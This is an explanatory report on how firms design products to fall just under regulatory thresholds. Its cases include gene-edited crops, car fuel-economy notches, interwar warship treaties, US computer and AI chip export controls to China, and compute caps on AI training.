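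Scientists disagree about what "could have produced" means. In thale cress, a weed that geneticists often study, about seven nucleotides in every billion change with each generation. At that rate, bread wheat, whose genome has roughly 16 billion nucleotides, would acquire more than 100 new mutations each generation, so 20 or even 60 edits are not an unusual amount of change. But random mutations mostly fall where they have little effect, whereas breeders aim edits at genes that matter. In 2018, scientists working on low-gluten wheat reported a line with mutations in 35 of the 45 related genes they had identified, a combination that nobody could expect to arise by chance.

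The French food safety agency, ANSES, questioned the scientific basis for the EU's criteria in 2023. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that changes of the same types and numbers occur in plants through natural or random mutation, and that the risks are similar. This is good evidence that the number of edits is not a danger in itself, but the number is also a poor guide to what a particular plant will do. If editing significantly changes a food's composition, the food may still need a safety assessment under the EU's separate law on novel foods, which offers some protection in the cases that matter most.

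How much harm the exemptions allow depends on which harm the GMO rules were meant to prevent. If the concern is foreign DNA, category 1 plants contain none. If it is heavier herbicide use, what matters is whether a plant tolerates herbicides, however it was bred. The EU regulation states that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet it restricts only the edited ones. Breeders can still use radiation or chemicals to produce herbicide-tolerant plants and sell them in Europe without GMO authorisation. The United States does not exclude edited herbicide-tolerant plants from its exemptions.

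People who do not want to eat edited food lose the most. Bags of category 1 seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and a public database will list the plants, but food made from them needs no label. Organic farmers may not use these plants, although traces they could not reasonably avoid will not count as a breach. Laboratory tests often cannot identify the plants, so anyone avoiding them has to rely on paperwork from the seed supplier onwards.

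The dispute over patents also continues. European law bars patents on plants produced exclusively by conventional crossing but allows them on edited plants that the new regulation treats as equivalent to conventional ones. J Kemp's *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (2026), a note by a firm of patent attorneys, reports that legislators rejected proposals to restrict these patents. Companies must instead disclose the relevant patents they know of when they apply for category 1 status. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic farming, warns that patents could concentrate control of the food system. The Commission must assess the patents' effects a year after the first products reach the EU market. By then, companies will already hold patents on the plants that breeders want to use.

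## Products designed to fall just under a numerical limit

The EU's limit of 20 changes per set of chromosomes in a gene-edited plant is a *threshold*, a number above which duties or bans apply. Legislators like thresholds because inspectors can check them and companies know in advance which rules will apply to them. But engineers also know the number, and they can often adjust a product that would have slightly exceeded it so that it falls just below.

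### How a threshold changes a design

Suppose a rule covers every product with a performance above 80. Each unit of performance that a maker gives up costs it 1, and being regulated costs it 30. The maker of each product chooses whichever costs less:

| Planned performance | Cost of redesign to 80 | Cost of being regulated | Maker's choice | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | None needed | 0 | No change | 75 |
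| 85 | 5 | 30 | Redesign | 80 |
| 105 | 25 | 30 | Redesign | 80 |
| 115 | 35 | 30 | Accept regulation | 115 |

The cost of redesigning a product equals the cost of being regulated at 110. Makers redesign everything planned between 80 and 110 down to 80 and leave products above 110 unchanged. Products then cluster at 80, with none between 80 and 110. No maker goes down to 70, because doing so brings no further benefit under the rule. If the legislature doubled the cost of being regulated to 60, makers would redesign products planned at up to 140, so heavier duties bring more products under the same threshold.

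In real markets, there are usually some products just above the limit, because some manufacturers find redesign expensive or cannot hit a number precisely. The cluster of products just below the limit is usually easier to see than the gap above it.

### Measuring the pile-up

Economists call the pile-up just below a limit *bunching*. Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold that cause it. At a *kink*, the rate changes, as when a tax takes 20 per cent of each dollar below $50,000 and 40 per cent of each dollar above. At a *notch*, the total jumps, as when everyone who earns more than $50,000 owes an extra $1,000. The rule in the example creates a notch, which gives a stronger reason to stay just below the line than a kink would.

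Researchers often study a cutoff by comparing cases just above it with cases just below, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that this fails when people can choose which side they are on. Bunching methods treat that choice as the thing to measure:

1. Sort the products into narrow bands and count the products in each.
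2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the threshold.
3. Read off the curve how many products those bands would have held without the rule.
4. Subtract this prediction from the actual count.
5. Adjust the curve until its total matches the real total, because the extra products at the threshold must have come from somewhere else.

Estimates of how many products were designed to fall just under a limit depend on the curve used to represent the distribution without the limit. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* notes that the standard method assumes the threshold affects only products near it. Products can also pile up near a threshold for reasons unrelated to the limit, such as a preference for round numbers. A useful check is whether the pile-up moves when the government moves the threshold.

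### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets drop in steps as weight increases. Until 2008, a car of 1,510 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car of 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. A company whose car weighed slightly too little for the easier target could therefore qualify for it by adding weight.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, grouped every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10-kilogram weight bands. They found 285 more cars in the 1,520-kilogram band than their curve predicted, or 3.75 times the predicted number. They estimated that carmakers had made about 10 per cent of all models heavier because of the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government introduced new steps at different weights in 2009, the clusters moved to those weights.

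Extra weight increases a car's fuel use, which the rules were meant to reduce, and makes the car more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee estimate that this added danger costs about $2,000 for each affected car. With 5 million new cars a year, a tenth of them affected, that comes to $1 billion a year, or about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

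In 2009, Japan introduced a subsidy for car models that met the new fuel-economy target for their weight. Most ordinary cars that came to qualify had become both heavier and more fuel-efficient. Among very small cars, known as *kei* cars, the target hardly varied with weight, and most of those that came to qualify had become more efficient and slightly lighter. Buyers of kei cars may care more about fuel economy, but the contrast suggests that carmakers added weight mainly where it made the target easier to meet.

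### Notches in car taxes

The United States has taxed cars with poor fuel economy since 1980. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon (mpg) owes $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted taxed models from 1991 to 2009, when the tax changed at ratings ending in .5. They found 150 models rated just high enough for a lower tax and 99 rated just too low for one. If each side were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Light trucks, which are exempt, showed no such pattern.

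The effect was larger at 22.5 mpg, the rating at which a car escapes the tax altogether. Of the cars within 1 mpg of that line, 82 per cent were above it, compared with the 57 per cent expected from the overall distribution.

In March 2007, Canada announced taxes and rebates with similar steps after companies had already designed that year's models, which made it possible to test how quickly carmakers can respond. Sallee and Slemrod looked at cars that had been close to a better step and whose fuel consumption changed the following year. Of these, 26 ended up just past the step and three just short of it.

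Engineers can make small changes to a car's fuel economy late in the design process by fitting a spoiler, using low-friction lubricants or reprogramming the gears. Some American sports cars force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, which improves the test result. Drivers can buy kits advertised as disabling this feature, and a car with a working kit presumably burns more fuel than its rating indicates.

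Companies also moved vehicles out of the taxed category. When the tax began to cover cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg in the mid-1980s, the market share of those cars fell sharply and that of light trucks jumped. Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to count as trucks. Chile once taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

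Sallee and Slemrod also estimated what the steps cost society. They assumed that each additional mile per gallon was worth $800 to society, the average rate of the tax. If a step is also $800, a maker whose car is rated at 14.4 miles per gallon saves $800 by gaining a tenth of a mile per gallon, so it will spend up to ten times what the improvement is worth. A maker at 14.5 saves nothing unless it can reach 15.5. On these assumptions, late adjustments around the steps left society $10.50 worse off per car, while a smooth tax at the same average rate would have left it $2.70 better off. The figures leave out the tax's influence on earlier decisions about engines and body shapes, which may have mattered more.

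Where a threshold depends on a company's size, the company can stay small instead of changing its product. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that livestock farms have done this to come under milder federal rules. In *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation* (2025), Dustmann and Zhang found that small Chinese carmakers cut production of petrol cars to avoid obligations under a credit scheme. The American Clean Air Act also exempts small polluters, but Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found no evidence that companies had limited their size in response, although they did find companies moving to less regulated counties.

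### Warships of 10,000 tons

Between the world wars, governments limited warships by weight. The Washington Treaty of 1922, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited other warships only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, negotiators dropped a limit on numbers after heated disputes and took the size limit from Britain's *Hawkins* class.

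Most cruisers of the time were much smaller than the *Hawkins* class, but the maximum soon became the standard size. A navy that ordered a 7,000-ton cruiser had to expect it to meet a foreign one of 10,000 tons. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire and could not afford that many at the new size. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, it therefore sought lower limits at conferences in 1927 and 1930.

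Because the treaty limited weight, designers had to take it from one part of a ship to add it to another. They generally favoured guns and speed over armour. The American *Pensacola* class carried ten 8-inch guns at more than 32 knots, with side armour no more than 4 inches thick. Italy's *Trento* reached 35 knots on trials and had less than 3 inches of side armour. Neither ship was well protected against guns like its own. The treaty's definition of weight also excluded fuel, so the *Pensacola* counted as 9,100 tons but displaced about 11,500 when fully loaded.

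Germany had not signed the Washington Treaty, but the stricter Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed in 1919, limited replacements for its old battleships to 10,000 tons each. The victors expected Germany to build slow ships for coastal defence. German designers saved weight with welded hulls and gave the *Deutschland*, which entered service in 1933, diesel engines for long voyages and six 11-inch guns. It could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships, though its armour was thin. It also exceeded the limit by several hundred tons, which made it a violation as well as a workaround. France responded by building a 26,500-ton battleship.

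### When redesign means the rule is working

A pile-up of products just under a limit shows that the rule has changed designs, but not whether the products have become less harmful. If a bridge can safely carry 40 tonnes, lorries that weigh 39.9 tonnes are what the authorities wanted. If harm is proportional to performance, as it might be in the worked example, redesigning a product from 105 to 80 removes almost a quarter of its harm, but redesigning one from 81 to 80 removes only about 1%.

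A limit often works because manufacturers have to give something up to meet it. Whitefoot, Fowlie and Skerlos (2017) note that American regulators did not consider carmakers' ability to trade acceleration for fuel economy when setting standards. Buyers of the slower cars lose acceleration they value, which is a compliance cost, but the cars burn less fuel and there is little harm leakage.

A numerical limit loses force when makers can lower the measured number without reducing the harm. This is easiest when the number is only a stand-in for what legislators care about. The Versailles limit was meant to contain the threat from the German navy, but tonnage was only a rough measure of that threat, and designers could get around it. In Japan, fuel economy was a reasonable thing to measure, but the government tied the target to weight, which companies could easily change. A stand-in can also become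 less accurate over time, as training compute would if better methods drew more capability from each operation.

Regulators need evidence other than the regulated number to tell the two outcomes apart. For cars, this might be how much fuel owners buy. Such evidence was harder to get for warships because their true fighting power became clear only in battle.

The overall effect of the Washington limits on cruisers is still hard to judge. They probably stopped cruisers from growing towards the size of battleships, which would have saved money, but they also encouraged navies to build cruisers larger than most of those they already had.

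### Remedies and their costs

Legislators can limit several attributes at once, so that designers cannot make up for reducing one by increasing another. The Washington negotiators feared that somebody would put a flight deck on a battleship and classify it as an aircraft carrier, so they limited the carriers' guns as well as their tonnage. But each additional limit requires more inspection, may rule out harmless designs, and creates another threshold to design to. In 1930, governments capped the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built large cruisers with fifteen guns of exactly that calibre, and replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed.

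A sliding scale removes the jump. If a tax rises by $80 for every tenth of a mile per gallon, a carmaker has the same reason to improve at 14.5 as at 14.4. Officials then need accurate measurements of every product, not just those near a threshold, and buyers may find the scale harder to understand. A sliding scale also does not fix a badly chosen attribute. Since 2012, American fuel-economy targets have followed a sliding scale that sets lower targets for cars with a larger area between their wheels. Companies still gain by making cars larger, but without steps, products do not cluster at thresholds and reveal the problem. Ito and Sallee's simulations favoured a single target for all cars, with companies free to trade credits. This approach suits harms that add up across many products, but not a weapon that is dangerous on its own.

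Some rules restrict a product according to its purpose. The Washington Treaty exempted transports and other vessels "not specifically built as fighting ships" from the 10,000-ton limit. A purpose test can cover a design that meets every numerical limit but still defeats the aim of the rule. However, companies cannot be sure in advance how officials will apply the test, and governments can disagree about a product's purpose. The Washington Treaty also banned preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, but it allowed owners to strengthen the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The naval treaty of 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, combined a purpose test with numerical limits. It exempted a support ship from the main limits only if the ship was not built to fight and had no large guns or torpedoes.

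Regular revision lets regulators respond to what designers have done. Japan has changed its fuel-economy standards four times since 1979, each time basing the new target for each weight class on the most efficient car in that class. Companies have to redesign their products after each change, and a company that knows its best car will set the next target has less reason to make that car exceptionally efficient. Rules that set dollar amounts weaken with inflation if nobody revises them. The American tax has kept the same amounts since 1991, so the reward for avoiding it has steadily shrunk in real terms.

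Limits are slowest to revise when the parties they restrict must consent. The naval powers had to hold a new conference for each revision, and Japan walked out of the last one in January 1936. A government that sets limits alone, as the United States does for exports of advanced chips, can change them as soon as it sees what manufacturers have built.

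## Computer and chip export controls since the 1990s

The United States has twice set numerical limits to keep fast computing away from rival militaries. In the 1990s, it limited exports of computers, and officials kept raising the limit as ordinary computers exceeded it. Since 2022, it has limited exports of AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed new chips to fit under each limit. Officials tightened the rules in response, then partly relaxed them.

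### The MTOPS limit

American officials rated computers in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a calculated measure of a machine's speed in ideal conditions. Exporters needed a licence to ship any computer rated above a set limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, explain that this system was simple at first because only a few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them.

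From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. The later figures below are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Seven increases in ten years raised the limit almost a thousandfold, about the same as doubling it every year. Officials were following the market, where by 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, around the level that had required a licence in 1996. Intel's Itanium processor reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of these processors was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new limit.

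Buyers could also link cheap computers, each below the limit, into a *cluster* that divided a calculation among them. A House of Representatives committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. Clusters worked best when each computer could do its part with little communication with the others. These computers were ordinary products, so they needed no redesign, unlike the cars and warships that engineers designed around a threshold.

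The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), which concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of some computer systems. A sensible limit therefore had to be high enough to leave computers that anyone could buy out of the controls, but low enough to cover those that foreign weapons programmes needed.

The follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set out three conditions for an effective control:

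1. Some important military problems require high-performance computers.
2. Countries of concern have the expertise to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make them possible to control.

The study found many military uses for fast computers but few that strongly met all three conditions. It concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". One difficulty was that much important military work needed little computing power. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a seventh of one Itanium processor's rating.

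GAO's *Export Controls*, a 2000 review by Congress's auditors, found that officials had justified raising the performance limit for computer exports by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. It also found that they had not clearly stated which security interests they wanted to protect at each level of performance.

Three expert reports in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping MTOPS. President Clinton also favoured ending the controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. By then, the rule had little effect. In the 2004 fiscal year, companies applied for licences to send China $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software, while American exports of computers and components to China were worth $780 million.

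Some experts suggested restricting the equipment that connects computers, which would make clusters less useful. Critics replied that other countries sold the same equipment cheaply. In 2022, American officials applied a version of the proposal to AI chips, whose fastest connections are built in.

### The first limits on AI chips

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's export control office restricted AI chips because China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China if a chip met both of these conditions:

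- bits per operation × trillions of operations per second = 4,800 or more
- data transfer to and from other chips = 600 gigabytes per second or more

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion, scoring 4,992, and transferred 600 gigabytes a second. The bureau said it would normally refuse a licence for chips that met both conditions.

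Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two numbers to escape the rule, and it chose the transfer rate. The A800 had the same score as the A100 but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

Developers spread the training of a large model across many chips. The chips repeatedly exchange partial results, so slower connections can leave them waiting for one another. If this delay had been severe, the A800 and H800 would have been poor substitutes for the A100 and H100.

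### DeepSeek's training run

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provided the best public evidence of what the H800 could do. In December 2024, it published a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model that scored close to leading American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s for just under two months, or about 2.8 million chip-hours in total.

The company estimated the cost at $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate covered only the training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and was far less than the price of the chips.

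DeepSeek's engineers designed the training around the slow connections. They limited how many groups of chips each piece of data could travel to and timed transfers to take place while the chips were calculating. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage communication. The export rule probably caused only part of this loss, since an H100 would also have spent some capacity on communication.

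DeepSeek therefore had to put considerable engineering effort into coping with the limit, but it lost little computing power. For a team this skilled, the H800 was close to a perfect workaround, and harm leakage was high if the harm is China's ability to train advanced models. Less skilled teams may have lost more. DeepSeek's efficient methods also contributed to the low cost, so the result does not reflect the H800 alone.

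The H800 did not end the chip shortage. The next rule stopped its sales to China after less than a year. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

### Total performance and density

In October 2023, the bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped. It explained that chips below the 2022 limits had remained useful for training advanced AI with military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old score with *total processing performance* (TPP), which is calculated in much the same way. It also added a second measure:

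performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

If the rule had limited only TPP, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones for the buyer to connect, much as buyers had clustered computers in the 1990s. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A chip a quarter of the size would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.

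The table sets out the main rules for data-centre chips going to China:

| Rule | Chips covered | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of at least 4,800 and transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s | Licence normally refused |
| October 2023, upper band | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Licence normally refused |
| October 2023, lower band | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Export possible after notice and a 25-day review |
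| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, with conditions |

The 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The exemption mainly covered ordinary consumer products.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It would have fallen into the lower band if its TPP had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2. The rule no longer covered connections and had never covered memory, so Nvidia made both fast on the H20. The figures below come from manufacturers' specifications. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, confirms the H200's arithmetic and memory figures.

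| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate between chips | Memory bandwidth | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Allowed until April 2025, then under licence |
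| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case from January 2026 |

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H800's arithmetic speed, which made it a poor chip for training large models, but it was much better at running them. A model produces an answer one short piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training far more than use.

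Redesigned chips kept Nvidia's Chinese business growing for a time. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) gives figures showing that revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024. The article describes a steady collapse because China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21.5 per cent to 13 per cent over the same period, but the share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. Although these totals cover all of Nvidia's products, they give little sign that the controls were hurting its sales in China.

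### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. The notice also covered chips with similar memory or connection speeds, both of which Nvidia had kept high in the H20. In July, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. But by then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

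In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip with more than six times the arithmetic performance of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect the following month. Its limit of 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) is more than four times the level at which the bureau had normally refused licences since 2023.

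Here officials drew the limit around existing products. The rule names the H200 and a competing chip from AMD, the MI325X, which Introl puts at a TPP of 20,800. Exporters must also meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
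- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The first two conditions leave little room for another chip like the H20. A new chip made only for China would not be on sale in the United States, and with no American shipments, the limit of half that volume would allow no exports to China. This discourages companies from designing chips to fall just below a threshold, without depending on regulators to choose the right technical measure. However, it works only because the government was willing to let China have a powerful standard chip.

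Few H200s reached China in the months that followed. By May 2026, the American government had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Official testimony in July 2026 still described H200 exports to China as minimal.

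Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, but did not say how much came from the H200 itself, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

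By this stage, the Chinese government was restricting the chip more tightly than the American government was. To create customers for Chinese chipmakers, it was increasing its own companies' losses.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The leading Chinese alternative is Ascend, a line of AI chips made by the electronics company Huawei. By Huawei's figures, the Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 12,800, about 80 per cent of the H200's and more than five times the H20's. Its memory bandwidth, 3.2 terabytes a second, is two-thirds of the H200's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Ascend chips as increasingly serviceable but still behind Nvidia's.

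Specifications probably make the 910C look closer to the H200 than it is in practice. Most AI developers have written their software for Nvidia chips, and adapting it takes time. Nvidia has also released two generations of chips since the H200.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips alone in 2026. If Huawei met that target, those chips would have as much arithmetic capacity as about 485,000 H200s, which is fewer than the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

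Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. McGuire favours strict controls. These 2026 figures are all forecasts or plans rather than counts of finished chips, but in all of them Huawei falls well short of Nvidia.

The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China and also tried to stop China from making substitutes. The October 2022 rules limited exports of chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and later rules limited exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. American officials wanted Chinese factories to make fewer advanced chips, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members wanted companies to make more of the alternatives to CFCs.

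### Whether controls created a rival

Companies warned from the start that controls would help foreign competitors. A member of Congress, commenting on the 2022 rules, passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. This is the theory of induced innovation applied to chips. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best products, they had little reason to adapt their software to a weaker domestic chip. Once they could no longer buy them, Huawei gained customers, revenue and engineers who could find faults in its products. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials eventually seem to have decided that selling the H200 could slow China's push for independence.

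Supporters of the controls reply that China was building this industry anyway. Its government had set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips years earlier, and Huawei released its first Ascend chip for training in 2019. In UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China largely refused the H200 because it preferred to develop its own industry. If Beijing will refuse better chips to protect Huawei, selling China more of them cannot do much to weaken the company.

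That refusal is the best evidence available, but it came after three years of controls. By then, American officials had allowed and then blocked the A800, the H800 and the H20, so Chinese buyers had good reason to doubt that the H200 would remain on sale. Chinese chipmakers also had reason to keep developing substitutes in 2025, even as the American rules eased, because their own government's import limits protected their market. CFC producers, by contrast, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s when regulation became less likely. The American chip controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers customers sooner, while export limits on equipment and memory kept them from meeting all the demand.

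Chinese companies have also been able to lawfully rent computing time in foreign data centres. UA.News reports that leading Chinese laboratories gained access this way to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and cannot be exported to China. On 16 November 2026, the American government issued a rule to prevent this. Large foreign data centres that want Nvidia's chips must now certify that they do not serve Chinese customers. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). His comment suggests that Huawei cannot supply enough chips of similar quality.

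## Smaller and more efficient AI models under a limit on training compute

American chip controls limit the hardware that Chinese developers can buy. Governments can also restrict AI models directly, and a limit on training compute is a convenient way to do so. But each year developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit that rules out a model today will permit an equally capable one later. How long this takes depends on how fast developers improve *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute. Researchers disagree widely about that rate.

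### Thresholds in law and proposed caps

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but none limits how much compute a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. They mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents.

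Some very capable models already fall below these thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch estimates that its training used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, but labels this estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds. The European Commission can respond by placing an individual model under the stricter duties or by changing the threshold.

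*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI much more capable than people as a threat to human survival. The draft proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because models could otherwise keep improving below the cap.

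### How long a cap delays a capability

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor every year:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ (yearly gain)^*t*

The capability fits under the cap once the left-hand side has fallen to the level of the cap. Solving for *t* gives:

years of delay = ln(compute needed now ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Take a capability that now needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A cap of 10^25 is 50 times lower, and MIRI's cap of 10^24 is 500 times lower. The table gives the delay for five rates of progress from the research literature:

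| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay under a cap of 10^25 | Delay under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 16× | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

Making the cap ten times stricter adds about two years of delay if efficiency triples each year, but less than seven months if it rises sixtyfold a year. A government that wants a long delay therefore has to slow efficiency gains, because even a very strict cap gains little time when efficiency rises quickly.

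The starting figure is as uncertain as the rate. "Compute needed now" should be the least compute any developer would need, and the first developer to reach a capability may have used far more. Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch's index. Just over two weeks after its release, the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores 146, a difference well within the margin of error. Its estimated training compute was about a hundredth of Grok 4's. The comparison is inexact because xAI spent an unusually large amount of compute on the later stages of training, which estimates for other models often leave out. Still, a cap of 10^25 in July 2025 would probably have delayed capabilities like Grok 4's by much less than the table suggests.

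### Why the estimates differ

The 3× rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The rate covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The rate of 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using results from 38 tests, then assumed that:

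capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The number *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where models in one family share the same methods, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which means compute efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

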